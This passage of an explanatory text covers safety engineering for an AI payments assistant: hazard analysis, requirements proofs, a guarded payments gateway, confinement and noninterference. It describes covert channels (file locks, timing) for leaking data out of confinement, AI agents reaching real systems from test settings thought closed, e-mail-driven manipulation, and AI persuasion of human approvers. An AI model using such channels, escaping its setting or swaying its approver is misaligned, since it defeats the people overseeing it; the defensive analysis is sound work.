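They then described the tools, messages and labels in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found a sequence in which private data went out in an e-mail. With the rules, it found no such sequence, but it still found useful ones in which the assistant created an event, moved it and told the participants. The useful sequences matter because a rule that blocked everything would also prevent every leak.

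This establishes that the design is sound for sequences up to the chosen length, provided that the labels are right. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that intercepts the actions. Their example also shows how a consequence can be lost when a requirement is rewritten as a formal rule. The requirement was to notify attendees, but the rule is to send them an e-mail, so a message that lands in a spam folder satisfies the rule while its recipient goes to the wrong room. Neither rule stops the assistant from moving an important meeting to make way for a trivial one, a danger that they mention themselves. Their worked example doesn't go through the four forms of unsafe action, but asking when the command "change this event" would be unsafe to give leads to that danger.

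### Hazard analysis for frontier AI

Companies building the most capable general-purpose systems, often called frontier AI, have been slower to adopt such methods. Mylius notes that their published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. He applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety argument for an AI agent working inside an AI company, and found technical, human and organisational causes of harm that the sketch did not make explicit.

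The finding is encouraging but limited. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so almost any careful reader could have added to it, and Mylius did not compare STPA with another method on the same case. He recommends that a company without a structured method assign one or two people to analyze a single threat, then record how much the analysis costs and whether it finds hazards that the company's existing process missed. That would be a better test than his, particularly if the people using the existing process did not know what the STPA team had found.

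He also expects language models to do part of the work, since STPA divides a large question into many small ones and records how the answers connect. That introduces another program that can go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a team that built a hazard-analysis tool around a language model and then applied STPA to the tool itself. The controllers in their diagram include the language model, the software that validates its work, and the engineer on call. The hazards they found include an unlogged call to the model, a report e-mailed with validation errors remaining, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis.

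The team derived 21 principles from these hazards for the analyses that the tool writes and 8 for the machinery around the tool, and linked each principle to the specific code that enforces it. These links let an outsider check whether a constraint has any effect, which the specialists reviewing the Mars lander had to take on trust. However, the team analysed a tool that it had built, and may have overlooked the same things when building it and when analysing it. If the payments company used a tool of this kind and left the warehouse out of the description, the analysis would look orderly but miss the empty crates, so somebody who knows the warehouse should check the description first.

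## Writing down the assumptions that join outputs to consequences

Hazard analysis produces constraints on a whole system, and many of them concern things that no program controls directly, such as whether a crate is empty. In the 1990s the software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out what people have to write down to get from such a constraint to a specification that a program can meet. Zave writes that requirements are only about the environment, meaning the part of the world the program is meant to affect.

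### The rule, applied to a lift

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains the rule with a lift. Passengers want the car to stop level with the floor, but the control program cannot observe the car's position or push it. It can only switch the motor on and off, set the motor's direction, and read a sensor at each floor. Jackson therefore separates three kinds of statement:

- The **requirement**, R, describes the environment as the customer wants it. A rising car should stop within half an inch of the chosen floor.
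- The **domain knowledge**, W, describes how the environment behaves whatever the program does. The sensor at a floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and a quarter of an inch above it. When the motor switches off, a rising car travels another 8 inches.
- The **specification**, S, describes only what happens at the interface. The program sets the motor to "up", switches it on, waits for the floor's sensor to come on, and switches the motor off.

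The specification is adequate if

W, S ⊢ R,

which reads "R can be deduced from W and S". In the lift, the sensor comes on 8.25 inches below the floor and the car travels 8 more, so it stops a quarter of an inch short. (The half-inch tolerance is added here to complete the example.)

Suppose the brake wears and the car travels 10 inches after the motor stops, halting 1.75 inches above the floor. The program has done what S requires, and the proof that it meets S is still valid, but R is false. The proof supports R only if W is true. When part of W is false, R may or may not hold, and the only way to find out is to look at the lift.

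Jackson insists that R must follow from W and S by deduction. Otherwise, the sentence "if W and S, then R" could be true only because of a fact that nobody wrote down, such as a caretaker adjusting the brake every month. To deduce R, someone would have to list the caretaker's work as an assumption, and others could then check whether he still does it.

Some requirements cannot be met by any specification. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if she gets out before reaching her floor. The program in an ordinary lift cannot detect which passenger pressed which button, so the customer would have to change the lift. The invoice company has the same problem with undelivered goods if its warehouse keeps no record of deliveries.

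### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

Software courses often teach the rule with the landing of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft on the ground but can destroy one in flight, so the A320's automatic systems block it until the aircraft has landed. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of lecture slides, give the usual derivation:

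- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- D1: the aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning.
- D2: the wheel sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- S: the software permits reverse thrust if and only if it receives pulses.

S, D1 and D2 together imply R. In the textbook story, the runway was wet and the wheels slid over the water without turning, so D1 was false and the software blocked reverse thrust when the pilot needed it.

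According to the official accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) transcribed, the reversers deployed only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, whether or not the wheels were turning. Compressing them took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each gear. The assumption in place of D1 was therefore that an aircraft on the runway has weight on both main landing gears.

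Warned of shifting winds, the crew came in about 20 knots faster than recommended and banked slightly right against a crosswind.

1. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway.
2. Four seconds later the pilot had set the reverser levers to full, without effect.
3. Nine seconds after the first contact, at 1,525 metres, the left shock absorber registered the ground. The reversers and the spoilers (panels on the wings that help an aircraft slow down) then began to work. The wheel brakes, which need the wheels to spin up first, followed about four seconds later.
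4. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died.

The water made the brakes less effective once they were working, and deceleration fell by about 30 per cent over the last 180 metres. But the water did not delay the reversers.

A rough calculation suggests that the nine seconds were important. At the report's average deceleration of 2.1 metres per second squared, an aircraft needs about 1,490 metres to stop from the speed it had when the left gear registered, but only 1,275 metres remained. From the higher speed at first contact it needs about 1,820 metres, and 2,030 remained. The calculation overstates what earlier braking could have done, because wheels that carry little weight brake poorly. The report also faults the crew for ignoring the tailwind shown on their own display.

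The assumption about the shock absorbers has two halves. The first, "if both are compressed, the aircraft is on the runway", prevents reverse thrust in the air, and it was true at Warsaw. The second, "if the aircraft is on the runway, both are compressed", lets the pilot brake. It was false for nine seconds, during which the crew could not override the system. Whether the aircraft was "on the runway" with weight on only one side depends on what that phrase means. Jackson and Zave ask for a *designation* of each basic term, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines as an informal description of what the term means in the environment. If somebody had written "on the runway means that any main wheel is touching it", the landing on one side would have been an obvious counterexample to the second half.

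### A daily cap for the payments assistant

The managers of the invoice company want no money to go to payees the company has not approved. In case some does, they also want to limit the damage with requirement R: no more than 20,000 euros a day goes to unapproved payees.

S is the output property that came closest to the daily limit. It requires the amounts in the assistant's instructions to total at most 20,000 euros between one input that announces a new date and the next. Jackson allows specifications of the form "whenever c is true do not permit e", where c depends only on past events at the interface and the program controls e. S has this form if c is "this payment would take the total since the last date announcement above 20,000 euros" and e is issuing the instruction.

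Four assumptions are enough to reach R:

- **W1.** Money reaches unapproved payees only through the assistant's instructions.
- **W2.** Each instruction moves no more than its stated amount in euros, and moves it only once.
- **W3.** The bank carries out each instruction on the day the assistant issues it.
- **W4.** The assistant receives a new date only when a new day begins.

By W1, the money that reaches unapproved payees on a given day is at most what the assistant's instructions move that day. By W2, this is at most the total amount in the instructions that the bank carries out that day. By W3, the assistant issued all of those instructions on the same day. By W4, it issued them between two date announcements, so by S they total at most 20,000 euros.

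Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* recommends *obstacle analysis* for finding out how an assumption might fail. The analyst negates the assumption, asks what could make the negation true, and continues until the causes are specific enough for an expert to judge how likely and how serious they are. His example is a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. Negating the assumption leads the analyst to the air conditioner, which also speeds up the engine, so on a hot day the brake might release while the driver is waiting. For the payments assistant, the method gives the following.

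| Assumption | Who could make it false | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | An employee, or a thief with her password, who pays from the same account | A line on the bank statement matches no instruction |
| W2 | A programmer whose update resends an instruction when the bank's confirmation is late | The same invoice number appears twice on the statement |
| W3 | The bank, if it holds weekend instructions until Monday | The dates on the statement differ from those on the instructions |
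| W4 | A stranger whose e-mail imitates a date announcement, or a technician who resets the clock | The assistant's log contains two new dates within 24 hours |

Most of these signs appear on the bank statement after the money has gone, so the company should compare the statement with the instructions every day, because the managers' monthly accounts would come too late. Van Lamsweerde also separates assumptions about what people will do, which he calls expectations, from hypotheses about how the world is. W1 is partly an expectation, and the company can support it with a rule that nobody else pays from this account, but it cannot instruct the bank in the same way.

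W3 is the assumption most likely to be false from the start. If the assistant issues 20,000 euros of instructions on each of Saturday, Sunday and Monday, and the bank carries them all out on Monday, 60,000 euros leave that day. Godfrey and colleagues list three ways to repair an argument that fails. The company can strengthen the specification, so that the assistant counts from one banking day to the next. It can weaken the requirement and accept a higher limit on Mondays. Or it can strengthen the domain knowledge, for example by moving to a bank that makes payments at weekends. The last repair is the easiest to abuse, because writing "the bank pays at weekends" into W makes the proof succeed whether or not the bank does.

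A second derivation uses different assumptions. Suppose the assistant also meets the output property "every instruction names one of the 40 approved payees", and add W5: the payment software sends the money to the account number on file, and that account belongs to the payee. W1 and W5 together imply that no money reaches an unapproved payee. If a fraudster changes an account number in the company's records, W5 is false, but he still gets at most 20,000 euros a day because the first derivation does not use W5. The second derivation still holds when a weekend backlog makes W3 false. If the assistant meets both specifications, R can fail only if W1 is false, or if W5 and at least one of W2, W3 and W4 are false. Both derivations need W1, so the company should secure it first. The company should not assume that the other assumptions fail independently, since an intruder in the payment software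 could make W2 and W5 false at once.

All of this assumes that the assistant meets its specification, S. Godfrey and colleagues note that for learned systems the specification is informal. The company could avoid much of this difficulty by putting a small conventional program between the assistant and the payment software to keep a running total and refuse any payment that would take it over the limit.

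### Proving the parts separately

If the company also writes the payment software, it can prove W2 instead of assuming it. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* organises such proofs. Engineers prove each component under stated assumptions about the others, and then prove that the others satisfy those assumptions. Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ for "whenever its surroundings satisfy A, component M guarantees G". The simplest rule is:

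from ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩, conclude that M1 and M2 running together guarantee G.

The word "true" means M2 needs no assumptions. If the company replaces M2, it only has to prove A again for the new version and can keep its proof about M1.

Proofs about two components can leave a gap when each assumes what the other proves. Suppose the assistant pays a monthly bill if it is on the payment software's list of genuine bills, and the software adds every bill the assistant pays to that list. Engineers can prove that the assistant pays only genuine bills if the list contains only genuine ones, and that the list gains only genuine bills if the assistant pays only genuine ones. Neither proof rules out a false bill that was on the list on the first day, which the company would then pay every month.

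The argument is sound if we index it by month. Let Lₙ be the statement that the list contains no false bills at the end of month n. The two proofs show that Lₙ implies Lₙ₊₁. If somebody checks the original list by hand and finds no false bills, that establishes L₀, and Lₙ follows for every later month by induction.

Contradictory assumptions are worse, because they entail everything. Suppose that W contains both "the bank carries out every instruction on the day of issue" and "the bank carries out nothing on Saturdays", and that the assistant issues an instruction on a Saturday. Let A be the statement that the bank carries out the instruction that day. Then W entails both A and not-A. A entails "A or R" for any statement R, and "A or R" together with not-A entails R. A proof tool would accept this proof of R, and would also accept a proof by the same steps that the company has never paid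 anyone.

For this reason van Lamsweerde requires the specification, the assumptions and the domain properties to be consistent with one another. One check is to have the tool try to prove a plainly false statement. If it succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other, but failure shows little, since the tool may have missed a proof. A better check is to ask for an example of an ordinary working day, with a few payments in it, that satisfies every assumption. Such an example shows that the assumptions are consistent, but they may still be false of the real bank.

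### Three verified systems and sixteen bugs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems whose developers had proved them correct: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three keep copies of the same data on several servers, and the hard part is the protocol that keeps the servers in agreement when machines crash and messages get lost. The code relies on a *shim layer*, a thin, usually unverified piece of software that handles the network and the disk. The proofs assume that the shim layer behaves in a certain way, and these assumptions serve as W.

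The group spent more than eight months reading code and testing, and found 16 bugs.

| Place | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi's server expected each client request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when the network delivered part of one |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar example program tested a condition that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report that a false program had passed |
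| Protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues list 16 bugs, with eight in Verdi's shim layer, three in Chapar's shim layer, two in specifications and three in tools, although one sentence in the paper gives four for the tools. Their finding of no bugs in the verified code depends slightly on classification. One of the Verdi bugs was a crash in code that a tool had generated from the verified program. It occurred when a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The function's logic was correct, but it ran out of memory, and the proof did not cover memory use. Fonseca and colleagues classified this as a shim-layer bug.

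Several of the bugs resemble the failures in the payments table. Chapar's servers were designed for a reliable network but used a method of sending that can deliver a message twice, and a repeated old update could overwrite a newer one. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The code did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the protection against repeated requests, the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included this property, and added a comment to the code saying so. The theorem therefore did not guarantee that an application built on IronFleet would be protected against duplicate payments.

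The faulty build tool shows why the tools need testing too. When the underlying prover crashed, the build tool accepted any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. Running the tools on programs that should fail exposes such faults. Fonseca and colleagues included such checks in a test kit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

The sample is small, and all three systems were research prototypes. The group concentrated on source code and specifications, so faults elsewhere, such as in the operating system, may be underrepresented. Even so, the result supports verification where people applied it. The group also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs, though it warns against comparing the totals directly. In the three verified systems, the proofs appear to have worked on the hardest part, and most of the faults lay in a few hundred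 lines at the boundary, where the developers relied on assumptions they had not proved.

### Two proofs about Wi-Fi

A device joining a protected Wi-Fi network uses a "four-way handshake", an exchange of four messages, to agree on a fresh secret key with the access point. The handshake was 14 years old and had a security proof when Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed how to attack it. In slides for a talk of the same title, Vanhoef (2017) points out that researchers had also proved the encryption protocol secure. Vanhoef later explained in a presentation to the Wi-Fi Alliance that the 2005 proof of the handshake showed that the negotiated key is secret.

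The attack leaves the key secret. To encrypt each packet, the device combines the key with a counter called a *nonce*, and it must never use the same nonce twice with the same key. The device installs the key when the third message of the handshake arrives, and starts counting from zero. If the fourth message does not arrive, the access point resends the third, so an attacker can cause a resend by blocking the fourth. The device then reinstalls the key and resets its counter, so it encrypts new packets with nonces it has already used.

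Wi-Fi encryption turns the key and nonce into a string of bits k and combines it with the message p to give c = p ⊕ k, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. If two messages use the same k, then

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂,

because k cancels out. An attacker who can guess one message can then read the other.

In assume-guarantee terms, the encryption is secure assuming that no nonce repeats under the same key, and the handshake guarantees that the key is secret. No component guaranteed that a device would install the key only once, so the two theorems, though both true, could not be combined to show that the whole protocol was secure.

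Closing the gap took a proof that covered the parts together. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presents the first formal model detailed enough to reproduce the attack when no countermeasures are in place. The model covers the handshake, the encryption and two further mechanisms, one of them for devices that go to sleep. It also allows the attacker to exploit a repeated nonce, which earlier models ruled out by assuming perfect encryption. The paper proves that the keys stay secret with certain countermeasures that Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested. In 2018, they had found new variants of the attack that bypassed their first fixes.

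The Wi-Fi standard is more than 3,000 pages long, and its mechanisms interact so closely that the researchers saw "little hope for modular reasoning". Assume-guarantee proofs work best when a short list of assumptions can describe each boundary, as W1 to W5 do for the payments assistant. The new proof covers the design of the protocol, so its guarantee applies to a particular phone only on the assumption that the phone's software follows that design.

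## Limiting what the model can reach

The argument for the payments company's daily limit assumed that the assistant meets its specification, which may be impossible to prove for a large language model. The company doesn't need that proof if it restricts what the assistant can reach, so that even a badly behaved assistant could do only limited damage.

Computer scientists were studying this approach long before language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on her confidential data. She could show wrong answers to the program's owner and ask for a refund, but she would probably never find out if the program passed her data to its owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the *confinement problem*, and he wanted a solution that worked for any program. He promised that no confined program could leak, but not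 that every program would still work when confined.

A proof that holds for any program also holds for a neural network whose workings nobody understands. The model's size, which makes output properties so hard to prove, no longer matters, but people do need to know every way the program could affect anything outside its limits.

### Ways out of a closed program

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program can write the data to a file that the program's owner can read, send him a message, or remember the data until he next runs it. Others use things that nobody designed for communication. The owner has to see the bill, so the program can encode data in the amount. If there are only 1,000 possible amounts, each bill reveals at most log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

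Even a file lock can carry data. Suppose that the operating system refuses to open a file that another program already has open. The confined program and a program run by its owner can then communicate through three files without writing anything in them:

1. To send a 1, the confined program opens the data file. To send a 0, it leaves that file closed. It then opens a "ready" file.
2. The owner's program keeps trying to open the "ready" file. When the system refuses, it tries the data file, where a refusal means 1 and success means 0. It then opens a "received" file.
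3. The confined program finds the "received" file busy and closes the "ready" file. The owner's program closes the "received" file, and both are ready for the next bit.

A program can also send a message by varying how heavily it loads the machine, because another program can notice the machine slowing down. Lampson pointed out that, with a suitable code, any slowdown greater than zero is enough to get the message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

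His simplest remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program. He thought this impractical, because even a routine request to the operating system is a call. Under his more usable rules, a confined program may call another program only if that program is trusted or also confined, and the customer decides in advance what goes into channels such as the bill. The operating system enforces the customer's decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding dummy disk activity. A customer who can tolerate a small leak can instead accept a limit on how much information each channel carries.

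All these rules except total isolation require a complete list of channels. Lampson thought there was "not likely to be any rigorous way" to compile one for even a moderately complex system, and this is still the weakest point of the approach.

### A rule on a channel

Jackson's scheme of requirement, domain knowledge and specification shows what a restriction on a channel can prove:

- **R:** A certain effect, such as money reaching a thief, never occurs.
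- **S:** The program that guards a certain channel lets no forbidden message through.
- **W:** The effect occurs only if a forbidden message goes through that channel.

S and W together imply R. The guard can be a short program, so proving S is feasible. W is an assumption about the world, and it can be false in two ways. The effect may occur through some other channel, or a message that the guard allows may cause it.

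### A fixed menu of outputs

The narrowest useful channel carries one of a few fixed replies. Snover's blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of an app in the television comedy *Silicon Valley* that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". Snover argues that the model's cleverness does not matter, because the system prevents it from doing anything else.

A very short program can enforce this menu. Let f be any model, and let g be a program that prints "HotDog" if the model's text is exactly that, and "Not HotDog" otherwise. Then

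∀f ∀x g(f(x)) ∈ {"HotDog", "Not HotDog"},

because g has no other case. An output property is about one particular f, whereas this statement begins with "for every model f", so the developer can replace the model without proving anything again.

Snover then imagines the same model recommending diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor to check them. If the menu there is "admit" and "send home", the channel is as narrow as the hot dog app's, but a single wrong reply could kill a patient. A menu makes a system safe only if people can tolerate every reply on it whenever the model might give it.

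The menu also doesn't restrict when the reply arrives. If an observer can distinguish 1,000 delays, a reply from the hot dog app can carry about 11 bits instead of one. Lampson's remedy would be to release every reply after the same delay.

### Isolated execution

Another approach lets a program compute anything but gives it almost no connections to the outside world. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro compare this to buying a calculator, in the days before wireless, from a manufacturer you do not trust. Its answers may be wrong, but you can safely enter your finances because you can see that no wires come out of the box.

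They describe how to get the same assurance in software. In an *object-capability* system, a program can act on something only if it holds a reference to it, which is a handle that no program can forge. A program can get a reference only from whoever started it, from somebody who already has one, or by creating the thing itself. Suppose a manufacturer, Max, gives a customer, Cassie, only the code for a calculator, and she starts the program herself. The program then begins with only the references she gives it, and she can trace everything it might reach without reading Max's code. If Max instead offers the calculator on a website, Cassie cannot tell what it is connected to. A company that uses a language model running on the supplier's computers has the same problem.

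Miller and Shapiro set covert channels aside, so their argument covers only the connections the system officially provides. Someone also has to make sure that the system has no other connections to the outside. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that AI agents under test had reached real systems from settings that people believed were closed. In Anthropic's case, neither the company nor its testing partner knew the setting was open.

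A proof about the permitted channels would have remained valid throughout, because the false assumption was that no other channels existed. That assumption needs its own evidence, such as a test before each use that tries to connect to the outside. It is also harder to rely on when the program inside is capable. Ordinary programs may run for years without anyone noticing a gap, but an agent that tries many ways to complete its task may find it on the first day.

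### Permission and authority

A useful model has to be connected to something, so its owners need to know what it could do through those connections. Miller and Shapiro distinguish between *permission*, which covers what a program may do directly, and *authority*, which covers every effect it can cause, including through the behaviour of others. In their example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob doesn't, but Bob is allowed to talk to Alice. If Alice sends him copies, Bob has the authority to read the file without permission.

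An administrator can look up Bob's permissions in the system's settings, but to find out what authority he has, she also has to know what Alice will do. She can get a cautious answer by assuming everybody will help Bob in every way their permissions allow. If no chain of permissions leads from Bob to the file, he has no authority over it. Otherwise, he may have some.

To rule out access that the connections might allow, we have to know how somebody on the chain behaves. Suppose Alice wants Bob to use a service called Carol for a while. Instead of giving him direct access to Carol, she gives him a small go-between program that forwards his messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. Judging by the connections alone, the go-between might one day give Bob direct access to Carol, but its code is only a few lines long, and anyone who reads it can see that it never does. A go-between can also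 forward only certain messages.

Some researchers had claimed that object-capability systems could not revoke access. Miller and Shapiro reply that these researchers considered only permissions. Bob never had permission to use Carol, so there was none to withdraw, but he loses his authority over her when Alice turns the switch. An earlier proposal would have given security officers a list of everyone with permission to use Carol, but for the same reason the list would not include Bob.

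Proving a limit on authority requires an exact definition of authority. Miller's definitions were informal, but *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal ones for a small programming language.

The payments assistant has permission to request payments and e-mail staff, but not to change a supplier's account number. The records clerk does have that permission. If the clerk would change the number because the assistant e-mailed him that the supplier had changed banks, the assistant has the authority to redirect the supplier's money. It doesn't have that authority if the clerk always follows the rule to call the supplier before changing the number.

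In Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked frameworks for managing what AI agents may do third in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from such rankings. A framework that tracked only permissions would miss the route through the clerk.

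### The payments gateway

The company can put a filter of this kind, called a *gateway*, between the assistant and the bank. Only the gateway holds the password to the company's account. It keeps the 40 approved payees with their account numbers, and the total T that it has paid out since the banking day began. The assistant can send it nothing but a payee, an amount and an invoice number. The gateway deals with one request at a time, in these steps:

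1. If the payee is not on the list, refuse.
2. If the amount a is not between 0.01 and 5,000 euros, refuse.
3. If T + a is more than 20,000 euros, refuse.
4. If this payee has already received a payment for this invoice number, refuse.
5. Otherwise, replace T by T + a, record the invoice number, and order the bank to pay a to the account on file.

The proof of the daily limit is short. T is 0 when the day begins and changes only in step 5, which adds the order's amount, a, to T and then sends the order. The gateway reaches step 5 only if T + a is at most 20,000, so T never exceeds 20,000. Because each amount is added before its order is sent, the day's orders never total more than T. This holds for every sequence of requests, including requests from an assistant that a thief fully controls.

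Trying to write the proof also exposes mistakes in the program. If step 2 checked only that the amount was at most 5,000, a request to pay −10,000 euros would pass and reduce T from 0 to −10,000, after which 30,000 euros could leave the account. If the gateway handled requests simultaneously, two requests for 5,000 euros arriving when T was 15,000 could both pass step 3 before either changed T, and the day's total would be 25,000.

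Suppose a fraudster controls the assistant and has tricked the records clerk into entering the fraudster's account number for one of the 40 payees. He can request four payments of 5,000 euros, each with an invented invoice number, so the worst daily loss is 20,000 euros. The limit on single payments only determines how many requests he has to make. Corrupting ten entries instead of one would not raise the worst daily loss, because the daily total covers all payees.

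The table shows what happens to the assumptions behind the limits. The gateway has taken the assistant's place in W1 and W4.

| Assumption | With the gateway in place | After one account number becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant meets its specification | No longer needed | Still not needed |
| W1: Money reaches unapproved payees only through the gateway's orders | Needed | Unaffected |
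| W2: Each order moves its stated amount, once | Proved for the gateway, assumed for the bank | Unaffected |
| W3: The bank pays on the day to which the gateway counts the order | Needed | Unaffected |
| W4: The gateway starts a new day only when one begins | Needed, but no e-mail can set the gateway's clock | Unaffected |
| W5: Each account number on file belongs to the payee | Needed for the rule that money goes only to approved payees | False |

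As in the earlier derivation, the daily limit still holds when the account number is false, because it does not depend on W5. If the fraudster had broken into the gateway itself, he could have removed the checks, and the limit would no longer have held.

The loss also depends on how long the fraud lasts. Comparing the bank statement with the instructions every day would not reveal it, because both show payments to the account on file. The company might find out only when the real supplier complains about an unpaid invoice. If the supplier allows 30 days for payment, the fraud could continue for about 21 banking days and the loss could reach 420,000 euros.

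The delivery-note rules from the hazard analysis can greatly reduce this if the gateway enforces them and also pays no more than the price in the original order. If the supplier delivers goods worth 3,000 euros that month, and the warehouse signs only for what arrives, the fraudster can divert at most 3,000 euros.

Even a perfect gateway would not stop a stranger's e-mail from influencing which of the 40 payees the assistant pays. Preventing that requires rules about where information may flow. The gateway also does not force the assistant to pay anyone, so suppliers may stop deliveries even when the gateway enforces every limit.

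### Budgets

The daily total is a budget. If each unit can do at most h of harm, and the harm adds up, a budget of B units limits the total harm to B × h. This works for money if the company can afford the loss, because losing 20,000 euros is then at most 20,000 times as bad as losing one. A budget of 100 e-mails a day protects much less, because a single e-mail can contain a password or mislead the clerk.

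Lampson's limit on the capacity of a channel restricts how many bits a program can leak through it in a given time. At one bit a day, a program needs 40 days to leak a 40-bit password and about 22 million years to leak a one-gigabyte customer file, so this kind of limit protects large secrets far better than small ones.

A budget also has to cover every system that can spend from it. If the company ran ten assistants, each with its own gateway and its own daily limit of 20,000 euros, together they could pay out 200,000 euros a day.

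### Holding irreversible actions for approval

The company can often correct a wrong entry in its own books, but it may never recover money that has gone to a thief. The gateway can hold actions that may be impossible to reverse, such as the first payment to a new account number, until a person approves them. The engineers can prove that the gateway never sends such a payment without approval, but how much the approval protects the company depends on what the approver knows and how carefully he looks.

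A delay can help too. If the gateway holds the first payment to any changed account for three days, the clerk has time to call the supplier, and the company can still cancel the payment if the supplier knows nothing about the change.

The assistant can also affect the world through the approver, who reads what it writes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI systems can change people's opinions through text. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it in a text chat with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, had researched the issues in advance, and were paid more the more they persuaded.

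In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a one-pound bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a chat on an unrelated subject. An AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

These experiments also tested a narrower channel. The AI systems normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI systems were held to roughly human length and speed, they were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. But those debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, so the restricted AI systems kept about 70 per cent of their original effect. Limiting the assistant's messages to 50 words would therefore still leave the approver facing something as persuasive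 as a champion debater.

The approver cannot rely on noticing when a claim is false. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and how strongly participants suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. This fading does not help with an approval, which takes a moment and may be impossible to reverse.

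The experiments make it unsafe to assume that a model's words cannot sway an approver, but they did not measure how often a clerk would approve a bad payment. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade. A clerk with a written rule and a phone number to call should be harder to persuade.

Withholding personal details about the approver from the assistant might not help much. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting findings on whether messages tailored to the reader are more persuasive. Keeping the assistant's prose away from the approver altogether is more dependable. The gateway can fill in a form from the company's own records, showing the payee, the amount, the date the account number last changed, and the delivery note. The assistant then influences the approver only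 by choosing which payment to request.

### What a narrow interface costs

A program can sometimes do the same job through a narrower interface. Miller and Shapiro point out that a game of Solitaire needs only a window, the player's input and perhaps a file for the saved game, yet on ordinary computers it runs with all of the user's authority and could search the user's e-mail for information to sell. They also compare two Unix commands that can make the same copy of a file. `cp` receives the names of the files, so it needs the power to open any file the user could name. `cat` can receive two files that are already open, and needs access to nothing else.

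Some restrictions make the payments assistant less useful. It cannot pay a new supplier until somebody adds one to the list, and it cannot settle a 12,000-euro invoice in one payment. If it may not write freely to suppliers, somebody else has to answer their questions. A menu of standard replies, such as "paid on" with a date, "waiting for the delivery note" and "a colleague will contact you", would cover many of these questions and leave little room for persuasion or leaks.

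The company can also reduce payment delays by matching its limits to its needs. Suppose genuine invoices total about 12,000 euros on an ordinary day and 35,000 on the last banking day of the month. With a daily limit of 20,000, invoices worth 15,000 euros have to wait at the end of the month. Raising the limit to 35,000 every day would prevent this delay, but it would increase the worst loss from a false account number over 21 banking days from 420,000 euros to 735,000. If the managers raise the limit only on the last day, the company can still pay every supplier on time, and the worst loss is 435,000.

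## Proving what information can influence

The gateway limits how much the company can lose in a day, but a stranger's e-mail can still affect which of the 40 approved payees the assistant pays. The managers' fifth requirement forbids this. Similarly, an assistant that never writes the password "swordfish" can still reveal it in code. In both cases, computer scientists try to prove that the stranger's words, or the password, have no influence on certain outputs.

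If the assistant would have sent exactly the same replies with a different password, no reader can learn anything about the password from those replies. Proving such a property therefore doesn't require a theory of what each reader can decode. The proof does have to assume that readers can observe only the replies, and that assumption has failed on real machines.

### Comparing two runs

Goguen and Meseguer gave the standard definition of noninterference in 1982, and computer scientists at the research institute SRI developed the theory. Purdue's lecture slides *Noninterference* emphasize that the 1982 paper separates the description of a system from the policy the system has to meet. Verification then checks the system against the policy.

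Suppose a "high" user has secrets and a "low" user should learn nothing about them. Let w be any sequence of commands from both users, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without the high user's commands. Let out(w) be everything the low user sees during w. The high user does not interfere with the low user if

∀w out(w) = out(purge(w)).

For example, a manager and a supplier share a system that numbers each document as somebody files it. The manager is the high user.

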